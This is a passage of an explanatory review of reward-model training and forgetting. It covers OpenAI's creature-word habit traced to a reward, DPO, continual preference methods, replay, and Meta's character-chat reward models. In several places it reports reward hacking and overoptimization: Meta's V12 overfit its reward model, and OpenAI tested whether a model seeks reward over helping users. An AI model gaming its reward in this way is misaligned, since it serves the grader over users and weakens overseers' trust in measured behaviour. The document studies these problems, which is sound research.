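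OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to instruct the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had published on GitHub before it explained the problem. Such instructions may only partly suppress a trained habit. After Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them under a system prompt that told it to refuse. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the full repair, though they would be a good test of its explanation.

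### What a less countable change would have required

OpenAI's account includes a change that is harder to count. Users had originally complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by looking for verbal tics, found some it could count, and traced those, but it does not explain what caused the overfamiliarity or say whether it went away.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed the habit only because it showed up as a single searchable noun. The post predicts that most such side effects will be harder to spot, for example changes in how often a model uses tools, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or how it frames an ambiguous question. The argument about searchability is convincing, but the post offers no data for its claim that these hidden cases are probably much more common than the visible ones.

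Even the goblin habit was hard to detect with a small set of test prompts. Arena, a site where people compare models, had plotted the rise of creature words in its own traffic, which independently confirms the trend but not OpenAI's explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* then tried to reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 was also asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it never mentioned goblins. The article took these results as evidence against the idea that the habit came from training on human feedback, and leaned toward coding personas as the trigger. Shortly afterward, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward.

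Most of these prompts asked for a single word, but the habit mostly appeared as metaphors in longer answers. The samples were also very small. If the share of answers mentioning goblins had risen from 0.1% to 0.275%, a test would need about 9,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. An evaluation with a few hundred prompts doesn't produce that many answers, though ChatGPT easily does.

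To measure a quality like overfamiliarity, developers would need a classifier instead of a word search, and the classifier's false positives can hide a change in a rare behavior. Suppose the classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags 1% of normal answers. The same rise from 0.1% to 0.275%, an increase of 175%, would then appear as a rise from 1.10% to 1.27%, an increase of 16%.

It would also be harder to find the responsible reward, because OpenAI's matched comparison depended on knowing which words to look for. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes a search that does not need this knowledge. The researchers chose pairs of answers to the same prompt that a trusted reward scored almost equally but the reward under study scored very differently. A language model then listed the features found in only one of the two answers, without judging which answer was better.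 This produced 2,369 descriptions from 228 pairs, which the researchers sorted into categories. In an earlier pilot that did not match pairs on the trusted score, differences in quality dominated the results. A search like this might have found the mentions of creatures before anyone knew to count them. However, developers would need a second score they trust and the ability to examine each reward signal separately, not only the combined total.

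Some traits are not visible in any single answer. A model can write the same good code whether it aims to help the user or to score well with the grader. Researchers at OpenAI test for the difference by training a model on documents about what its grader rewards, such as one style of loop over another. If the model switches to that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users want it too. The researchers therefore instill contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users want, and check which the model follows. This test requires specially trained copies of the model, so reading ordinary traffic would not reveal the trait.

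## Training on one preference after another

Each of the two OpenAI incidents involved many changes at once, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of one addition. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which they trained a language model on one preference, then on a second, and measured how much of the first remained. The amount varied widely. In one dataset, harmlessness training erased most of an earlier gain in helpfulness. In another, helpfulness training left an earlier gain in harmlessness intact.

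The policies were trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, so the results apply to reward models only through a formula that connects a policy to a reward.

### DPO and its implicit reward

Rearranging the ideal-policy formula from the GPT-4o example expresses the reward through the ideal policy π\* and the reference model π_ref:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the margin depends only on probabilities that the policy and the reference model can supply. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy π on it directly:

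loss = −log σ(β [log(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − log(π(worse) / π_ref(worse))]).

The term β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is called the policy's implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.3 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Every margin is then 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves the probability of the worse one, the margin rises to 0.3 × log 4 = 0.42 and the loss falls to 0.51.

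Any DPO policy can therefore rank answers as a reward model does, but it may not forget in the same way. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward heads that used the same data, loss and starting model. The implicit rewards often generalized worse, especially when the wording of the answers changed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found the same gap with unfamiliar prompts and with answers from other models. Neither paper tested forgetting, so it's unclear whether a reward head would have forgotten more than Bhandari's policies or less.

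The margin also doesn't reliably predict what a policy writes. If training cuts the better answer's probability to a tenth and the worse one's to a hundredth, the margin rises by 0.69 even though the policy now rarely gives either answer. Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed answers and generated no text, so they measured preferences but not behavior.

### Four pairs of preferences in both orders

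They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained an adapter with about 1% as many parameters as the model. Each stage was one pass through at most 9,000 preference pairs, and the second stage used no data from the first. The four datasets were chosen to differ in how the two objectives relate:

- HH-RLHF has separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, with less than 1% of prompts in common and no pair labeled in opposite ways.
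- HelpSteer2 rates answers for verbosity and coherence, which can interfere because extra detail may cause an answer to lose focus.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, so the signal is much stronger.
- UltraFeedback rates instruction following and honesty, which tend to reward the same answers.

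During training, Bhandari and colleagues used the model at the start of each stage as the DPO reference. For evaluation, they always used the original model as the reference, which keeps the margins comparable. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favors the better answer more strongly than the original model did. The original model scores 50% by definition, so an accuracy near 50% means little of the training's effect is left, even if the model still ranks most pairs correctly.

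| Dataset | Order of training | Margin on the earlier objective, before and after the second stage | Accuracy on the earlier objective, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
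| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

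In the first row, helpfulness accuracy lost two-thirds of its gain above the 50% level. A developer who tested only the new objective would have missed the loss, because harmlessness accuracy rose from 41.1% to 59.7% in the same stage.

Harmlessness held up on PKU-SafeRLHF but declined on HH-RLHF. Its margin before the second stage was 15 times as large on PKU-SafeRLHF, and a disturbance that would reverse a small margin may not reverse a large one. These results therefore don't show that safety training is durable in general.

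For helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean margin nearly doubled while accuracy fell by almost ten points, so the mean margin alone can be misleading. This can happen when the margin rises a lot on a few pairs and falls a little on many. For example, if the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5 on six pairs in ten and rises from 0.5 to 4 on the other four, the mean margin rises from 0.5 to 1.3 while accuracy drops from 100% to 40%.

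The published figures also allow a rough forecast of the old preference's margin after training on a new one. Harmlessness training applied to the original HH-RLHF model lowered its helpfulness margin by 0.508. Subtracting this from the 0.731 gained in helpfulness training gives 0.223, close to the 0.228 measured after both stages. The same calculation comes within 13% of the final margin in six of the eight sequences and misses by 20% and 28% in the other two. A developer could therefore train the original model on the new preference alone, test the old preference, and estimate the average damage before updating the validated model.

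This works less well for accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training alone left helpfulness accuracy at 51.4%, about chance, but it lowered that accuracy by 9.9 points when the model had already learned helpfulness. One explanation is that the training raises or lowers individual margins more or less at random. Pairs with a margin of zero would then split about evenly between right and wrong, while many small positive margins would turn negative.

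These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and a single random seed. With 1,000 test pairs, sampling error can't explain a drop of ten points, but the smaller differences could change in another run.

### Which pairs changed

Bhandari and colleagues also divided the held-out pairs into quarters by how strongly the model favored the better answer after the first stage. In six of the eight sequences, the quarter with the strongest preferences changed most, but not always in the same direction. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, that quarter's average margin fell by 0.093, while the weakest quarter's barely changed. On UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter's average margin rose by 0.805 in one order and 1.027 in the other, compared with 0.106 and 0.019 for the weakest.

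Large losses among strong preferences may do little harm if the ranking survives, whereas a small loss can reverse a weak one. The quartile analysis doesn't count reversals, so it gives no negative flip rate. (FlipGuard, a method for preference training, targets such regressions directly.)

The quartile analysis uses a different margin from the table. It takes the difference in average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The table shows a loss on verbosity after coherence training, but 60.9% of the verbosity pairs improved by the per-token measure. Dividing by length probably matters here because the preferred answers tend to be longer. Developers should choose the measure before the update so that they can't later pick whichever one shows no forgetting.

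### Whether the two objectives pull against each other

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that forgetting probably does not happen mainly because the new objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the old one. They compared the gradients of the new and old losses on a fixed batch by measuring the cosine between them, which is −1 when the gradients are opposed and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to 0.028. They suggest indirect drift or unequal signal strength as the main cause instead, though they call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on old data, would have little to remove in these cases.

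However, the cosines on UltraFeedback were only 0.004 and −0.001, even though the later training there greatly strengthened the earlier preference. A cosine near zero therefore can't rule out that one objective harms another. The adapter has 84 million parameters, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so a value of −0.007 might reflect a weak but real opposition that adds up over hundreds of steps. The paper doesn't compare two batches from the same objective, which would indicate how large a cosine to expect.

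Their other test is less informative because it can't show whether the second stage undid what the first had taught. They compared the adapter's movement in the second stage with its position after the first, and again found right angles. But that position consists mostly of random starting values, because part of every adapter is initialized randomly. For an adapter of this size, the standard initialization gives a vector of length 48.9 before any training, and the lengths reported after the first stage are 48.8 to 49.4.

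### CPPO and COPR

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to prevent this kind of forgetting. It modifies PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by giving each answer that the policy writes two weights. The learning weight controls how much the policy learns from the answer's reward, and the retention weight controls how strongly a penalty keeps the answer's probability near its old value. If an answer is likely and scores well, both weights go up. If it is likely but scores badly, or unlikely but scores well, the learning weight goes up and the retention weight goes down, because its old probability needs to change. If it is unlikely and scores badly, the method treats it as noise and lowers both weights.

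The test of CPPO used summaries of Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other topics. A larger reward model trained on all the data scored the summaries. During the second stage, ordinary PPO's score on relationship posts fell by 0.08 points, while CPPO's rose by 0.16. CPPO was already well ahead after the first stage (3.18 for its better version, against 2.63 for PPO), so much of its final lead comes from better learning rather than better retention. The retention penalty also helped, since CPPO lost 0.14 points without it.

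The same paper has direct evidence about reward models, which is rare in this literature. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from the first domain and then continued on the second:

| Reward model | Accuracy on the first domain | Accuracy on the second domain |
|---|---|---|
| After the first domain | 74.4% | – |
| After the second, no protection | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After the second, with a penalty on changing important weights | 72.0% | 74.8% |

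The first domain had more than 45,000 test comparisons, so the loss of 4.7 points is not sampling noise. The model that forgot more scored slightly higher on the new domain, so a test on that domain alone would have made it look like the better model. The forgetting also seems to have carried over to the policy. A policy trained with ordinary PPO lost 0.144 points on the first domain when it used the unprotected reward model, and 0.080 when it used the protected one.

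*COPR* (2024) avoids reinforcement learning. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so repeated training on a few stored pairs can keep widening their margins. COPR instead gives each answer a fixed target. It converts human rankings into evenly spaced rewards and uses the ideal-policy formula to calculate each answer's target share of the probability. With two equally likely answers and β at 1, the better one's target is 73%, and training doesn't push its share past that. For earlier tasks, COPR stores 5% of the data along with the old targets. If the policy moves further from those targets than it was when the new task began, COPR automatically increases the penalty.

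The test trained on three tasks in sequence, which were dialogue, summaries and movie reviews. COPR's average score was 0.774, against 0.758 for DPO with the same amount of replay, and it came within about 0.02 of full retraining on every task. But its forgetting score was higher than DPO's (0.029 against 0.024), so its advantage was in overall performance. The amount of stored data made a larger difference to forgetting, which was 0.041 with 1% replay and 0.019 with 10%.

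A successor, *LifeAlign* (2025), concentrates training on preferences that are new or uncertain and consolidates what it learns into a longer-term memory. It reports better retention than earlier methods but still needs to replay old data, and it leaves a version without replay to future work. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) raises the more basic problem that new preferences may conflict with old ones. Someone then has to decide which values to keep, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts. CPPO and COPR were tested on different topics or tasks, where the right outcome is to keep everything, so those tests provide little evidence of how the methods handle preferences that change.

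### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning largely avoids forgetting, unlike supervised fine-tuning. This argument applies mainly to the policy, because reward models normally learn from fixed preference pairs. Updating a reward model is therefore closer to supervised training, even if the policy later learns by reinforcement.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on math, science questions or tool use, one task at a time, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores stayed almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task improved. Supervised training reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores much more. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution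 close to its starting point, while supervised examples can move the model arbitrarily far from it.

One test of this explanation used a small image network that had to name any digit with the right parity, so "2" and "8" were equally good answers for a picture of a 4. Supervised training on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it caused less when the labels were the correct ones that required the least change from the original network. This suggests that the choice of training target matters more than the algorithm, which is encouraging for methods that update reward models.

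Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven image-and-text tasks in a row. Accuracy fell from each task's peak by an average of 10.4 points with supervised training and 2.3 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. However, the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high. The GRPO model also had less to forget on some tasks because it had learned them less well, reaching 41.3% on medical images where supervised training reached 62.2%.

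Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, repeated the exercise with five tasks released in 2025, such as navigation, puzzles and financial charts. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Training method | Mean accuracy right after each task | Mean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
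| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (a newer variant of GRPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO (their own method) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Supervised training still lost the most, 22 points against 14 for GSPO. The results support the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less, but contradict the stronger claim that it hardly forgets. The averages understate the losses because they include the last task, which was not followed by any training that could cause forgetting. On the smaller 2B model, GSPO raised navigation accuracy to 68.0%, but accuracy fell to 20.6% after training on three more tasks.

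The studies most likely disagree because their models had different amounts to learn and then lose. Lai and colleagues used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which may have already seen similar material. It scored 90.5% on one of them before any training. Luo and colleagues chose recent tasks with low starting scores. Shenfeld and colleagues added only one task and measured abilities from the model's original training. The choice of which abilities to measure can't explain the whole disagreement, because Luo and colleagues also tested general benchmarks, where the average fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and 50.9% with GSPO. No one has yet separately varied the age of the tasks, their difficulty and the number of tasks in the sequence.

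The papers also disagree about the KL divergence from the old model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence measured on the new task predicts forgetting well, explaining 96% of the variation in the small network and 71% in language models. Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence on the old tasks is what counts, and prove that

drop in average reward on an old task ≤ B √(H × D / 2),

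where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The bound is loose. With B = 1, H = 200 and D = 0.001, it still permits a drop of 0.32. But it does explain why an ordinary KL penalty, calculated on new prompts, is unreliable protection. In their experiments, the penalty improved GRPO's final accuracy on the 4B model and reduced it on the 2B model. The goblin experiments point the same way, since there a penalty on prompts outside the new training protected the default behavior.

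Calculating the divergence on old tasks requires old prompts, which developers may no longer have. CPO avoids this by recording which weights moved most during each task and penalizing later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave almost no benefit (56.2% at the end), so the choice of weights matters. The tasks all had checkable answers, and it is not yet known whether protecting weights this way would preserve something like honesty in a reward model.

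## Retraining a reward model on all the data collected so far

CPO and COPR try to preserve earlier learning with little or no old data. Developers who have kept their old preference pairs can more simply add the new pairs and retrain the reward model on everything. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons of its latest policies' answers, mixed them with the existing data and trained a new reward model each round.

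*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a version of this procedure and proves that cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best possible policy, grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. However, the analysis assumes that one idealized judge provides all the labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change in what developers want.

### Meta's reward models for character chat

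*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the main reward model learned from their choices. As new batches of these labels arrived, the team retrained the reward model on all the batches collected so far.

They then tested four versions on four batches from late 2024. These are the accuracies on "static" data, for which annotators judged replies to a finished conversation. Bold marks the batches each version was trained on.

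| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September version | **72.5%** | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October version | **71.5%** | **72.1%** | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November version | **73.2%** | **74.3%** | **72.5%** | 61.9% |
| December version | **74.2%** | **73.5%** | **75.4%** | **74.2%** |

Each column shows how accuracy on one batch changed as the reward model changed. Accuracy on the September batch fell by a point in October but ended 1.7 points above where it started. Accuracy was lower on a second set of labels, which came from annotators who chatted with the characters live, but the model retained its accuracy on the old batches about as well. The largest drop from one version to the next was two points, which could easily be sampling error if the test had around 1,000 pairs. The reward model in the CPPO experiment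 lost 4.7 points without replay or other protection.

The comparison with CPPO is loose. Meta's table has no version trained only on the latest batch, so it can't show how much the old data contributed, and it gives averages rather than negative flips. Nie and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the table's test pairs out of training. If some were used in training, the bold figures partly measure memorization.

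### Whether the batches disagreed

Nie and colleagues credit the stable scores to annotation guidelines that they changed as little as possible. This is plausible, but consistent guidelines also made the reward model's task easier. If annotators apply the same standard in September and December, training on the new batch doesn't push the reward model to reverse its old judgments.

The accuracies on unseen batches suggest that the new batches were unfamiliar to the earlier models rather than in conflict with their training data. A model trained on one set of labels should do worse than chance on a set that conflicts with it, as Anthropic's researchers found when they trained reward models only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness. At Meta, no version scored below 50% on a later batch. However, an accuracy near 50% could also come from a mixture of pairs that agree with the old standard and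 pairs that oppose it.

The team is known to have changed its standard once, adjusting its guidelines and data after V12, released in late November, used too many emojis. The December batch may include labels made under the new guidelines, and accuracy on the older batches barely changed. But the few pairs in which emojis decided the label have little effect on an average over all pairs. Old pairs in which the emoji-heavy reply won would also have stayed in the training data, so the reward model would have kept learning the earlier standard from them.

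Noisy labels make small losses in accuracy harder to detect. In a separate experiment, the team had three annotators judge each pair. Training on the pairs with unanimous labels raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on a test set of unanimous pairs. On a test set that used one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy stayed at 59.0%. A four-point loss could go undetected in the same way. If a fraction e of test labels are wrong at random, the measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a four-point loss would be measured as two points.

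The policy can also get worse while the reward model keeps its old accuracy. The reward model scored V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that V12 had overfitted to the reward model and decided to keep future win rates below 65%. Yet V14 reached 68.1% on user traffic, also won on internal traffic, and had the largest gain in breadth of engagement of any version. Disagreement between the two kinds of traffic may therefore be a better warning than a high win rate.

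Meta also used replay for the policy, mixing Llama 3.1's original fine-tuning data into training to maintain general abilities. From V8 to V14, however, the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, while the score on HumanEval, another programming test, stayed at 76.2%.

### Four rounds of retraining

V12 appears to be a case of overoptimization, which is reward hacking against a learned reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how overoptimization changes when developers repeatedly collect preferences, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

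The experiment ran for four rounds with small models. In each round, the latest policy (410 million parameters) wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges and picked the better answer. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and the policy trained on its scores. The 7-billion-parameter model then measured how good the policy had really become. Most results come from eight random seeds.

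The experiment compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds did best |
| Reward model | Latest; several models' scores combined; several models' weights averaged | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Latest; a blend of the previous round's start and end; the original fine-tuned policy | The original was most robust |

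With a single round, the policy's true score turned negative once its KL divergence from the original passed about 200. After four rounds, every way of combining the data kept the score positive at that divergence when the policy restarted from the original each round. Training on all the data had its clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

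However, training on all rounds also meant training on up to four times as much data. The fixed-size sample, which included old pairs without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. So most of the benefit in this study probably came from more data rather than from old data specifically. Wolf and colleagues did not test whether the reward model still ranked the first round's pairs correctly, and their simulated judge never changed its standard.

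In an earlier experiment on helpfulness, Anthropic's researchers compared two policies whose reward models were trained on the same amount of data. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 early comparisons, and the second from a mixture of one-third early comparisons and two-thirds comparisons from later models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence for adding new data, but the experiment didn't test leaving out the early data.

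The starting policy mattered a great deal. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from overoptimization, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending recovered part of the loss. Restarting from the original policy discards unwanted behavior along with useful learning, so it could also interrupt a loop like the one behind OpenAI's goblins, if developers don't return the old outputs to the training data.

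When the reward models were larger, at 160 million parameters, combining them became more competitive with combining their data. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of all the reward models, or using the lowest score, worked nearly as well as training on all the data. This could help a developer who has kept old reward models but not the pairs they were trained on, although training the policy then requires running several reward models at once.

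Retraining on all the data requires more training each round as the archive grows. If each round adds a batch of the same size, four rounds require 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches' worth of training, compared with 4 if each round trains only on the new batch. Twenty rounds require 210 instead of 20.

### Llama 2 and the rhyming poems

Meta had seen an earlier model lose a skill when it was trained without old data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a series of chat models trained by rejection sampling. For each prompt, the current model wrote several answers, the reward model picked the best, and the next model learned to imitate it. The third version trained only on answers from the second. It was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems.

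The team then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. They report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures. They had found the regression by reading outputs, so they could have missed similar losses in less noticeable skills.

This method replayed old answers to train the policy, whereas Meta's later work on characters replayed old data to train the reward model. Replay suited the problem because a good rhyme from the first version is still good. If the old answers contained an unwanted habit, replaying them would restore it just as effectively.

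### How the mixing ratio changes a concept's weight

Adding a large dataset can weaken an old concept even if developers keep every old pair. Suppose a reward model trains on two public Anthropic datasets, which *Llama 2* lists as containing 43,966 pairs about harmlessness and 122,387 about helpfulness. The harmlessness pairs make up 26.4% of the total. If the developer adds 1,038,480 pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, that share falls to 3.6%. A training batch of 512 pairs would then contain about 19 harmlessness pairs, down from about 135.

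A crude reward model shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose it scores answers only by how detailed they are, and does so in the same way for dangerous and ordinary requests. Suppose also that the less detailed answer wins every harmlessness pair, while the more detailed one wins 60% of the other pairs. Before the addition, those other pairs make up 73.6% of the data, so the more detailed answer wins 0.736 × 0.6 = 44% of all pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the margin for detail is log(0.44/0.56) = −0.24, so the model scores less detailed answers higher and ranks every harmlessness pair correctly. After the addition, the other pairs make up 96.4% of the data, and the more detailed answer wins 0.964 × 0.6 = 58% of all pairs. The margin rises to 0.31, and the model ranks every harmlessness pair incorrectly. Its accuracy on the full mixture still rises from 56% to 58%, so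 a test set with the same proportions as the training data would show an improvement.

In this example, harmlessness needs more than a sixth of the total weight to keep its ranking, so the developer could count each harmlessness pair slightly more than five times. The developer could also give every dataset equal weight, as *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) does with robot tasks so that larger datasets don't get more of the training. A third option is to use only part of the new data. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared three training mixtures for a reward model. The mixture of 5,000 counseling pairs and 5,000 general pairs had the best average accuracy on counseling and a general benchmark.

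Real reward models can recognize different kinds of prompts, so dilution usually does less damage than in the example. When Anthropic's researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Adding data about summaries did not measurably harm large reward models, presumably because judging a summary rarely conflicts with judging whether an answer is harmful.

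For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it thought the tension between the two goals might make it harder to train a single model on both. It still included about 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training. This data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, where safety labels alone give little guidance about which answer is better.

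### Old labels that no longer apply

Replay preserves the standards in the old labels, including any that the developers have abandoned. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI warn that changes in models and their use may require costly new data or relabeling. Suppose 3,000 old pairs prefer a refusal to a certain kind of medical question, and 1,000 new pairs prefer a careful answer. If the reward model can't distinguish the two sets, the loss is lowest when it gives the careful answer a 25% chance of winning. The careful answer's reward minus the refusal's is then log(1,000/3,000) = −1.10, so the reward model still favors refusal.

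*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) addresses changing preferences by giving older pairs less weight in DPO. If each pair loses half its weight every round, the 3,000 refusal pairs from three rounds ago count as 375, and the careful answer now wins with a margin of 0.98. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), such discounting keeps regret bounded as preferences drift, while standard DPO gets worse. But because the discount depends only on age, a three-round-old safety set whose labels are all still valid would also shrink to an eighth of its weight.

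Relabeling only the affected pairs avoids this, but developers have to find them first. Before each update, they could ask current annotators to judge a random sample of old pairs and look for topics where the new labels differ. They would need repeated judgments to tell a new standard from ordinary inconsistency. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes the related point that researchers need data collected over time to see whether and how people's preferences change.

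Using the new reward model to filter the collected data is riskier. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a method for reward models that judge text and images, retrains on old and new data together, then uses the retrained model to filter the whole set again, keeping pairs whose labels match the model's judgments. This can remove labeling errors, but if the model has forgotten an old judgment, it can also remove old pairs that were labeled correctly. Developers who filter this way should keep an untouched copy of the old test pairs.

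### When the old data is gone

Developers sometimes can't replay the old pairs because, as Luo and colleagues note, earlier data is often unavailable for privacy and efficiency reasons. If only a small sample survives, developers can replay it or, as *HPSv3++* (2026) does, use it as a reference for gradients.

If no sample of the old data is available, the old model may be able to generate a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) had language models generate their own replay data before learning something new. In a small-scale experiment, this eliminated forgetting. The most effective version penalized changes in the model's predictions on the replay data, whether that data was real or generated. Forgetting also depended on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates, so replay alone may not be enough.

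A typical reward model outputs scores and can't write its own examples, so developers would have to adapt the method. They could have a policy write pairs of answers, score them with the old reward model, and train the new one to keep the same score margins wherever the new concept should make no difference. This would copy the old reward model's mistakes and preserve its behavior only on topics the prompts cover. Developers would also have no human labels to check the result against unless they had kept some of the original test pairs.

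## Extending an image reward model with gradient projection

Developers who still have their old preference pairs can use them to guide an update without training on them in the usual way. *HPSv3++* does this for a reward model that scores images generated from text prompts. It starts from HPSv3, which Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained on about 1.5 million comparisons of generated images and real photographs.

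The update had to cover a newer image generator, Qwen-Image, and two qualities: text-following (how faithfully an image matches its prompt) and aesthetics. Qwen-Image produced six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and annotators picked the best and worst for each quality. After cleaning, about 95,000 text-following pairs and 117,000 aesthetic pairs remained.

Training had two stages. Stage 1 trained the whole model on the new pairs, using gradient projection to protect the old judgments. Stage 2 taught the model to adjust its scores to the generator and to how far that generator had been trained.

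### The projection rule

The gradient of a loss lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let g_new be the gradient on a batch of new pairs and g_ref the gradient on a batch of old ones. A step of size η against g_new changes the old loss by about −η(g_new · g_ref), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If this inner product is positive, the step lowers both losses, and stage 1 uses g_new as it is. If it is zero or negative, stage 1 replaces g_new with

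g_proj = g_new − [(g_new · g_ref) / ‖g_ref‖²] g_ref.

The inner product of g_proj and g_ref is zero, so the step leaves the old loss unchanged to first order, meaning when the step is small enough that the loss's curvature is negligible. The step still lowers the new loss unless the projection removes all of g_new.

When the gradients conflict, the formula adds a positive multiple of the old gradient to the new one. Projection is therefore a kind of replay that recalculates the weight on the old data at every step. The weight is just large enough to cancel the expected damage, and it is zero when the gradients agree. Ordinary replay trains on the old pairs even when the gradients agree, so it can repair earlier damage, which projection does only by chance. Both methods need the old data, and Stage 1 drew its reference batches from 285,000 old pairs. Each step also required an extra pass through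 the model.

### A-GEM, orthogonal gradient descent and elastic weight consolidation

*HPSv3++* calls its method orthogonal gradient descent, but it uses the same rule and formula as A-GEM, an earlier method for training one network on a series of tasks. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) keeps some examples from old tasks, computes one average gradient on a random batch of them, and projects the new gradient only when the two conflict.

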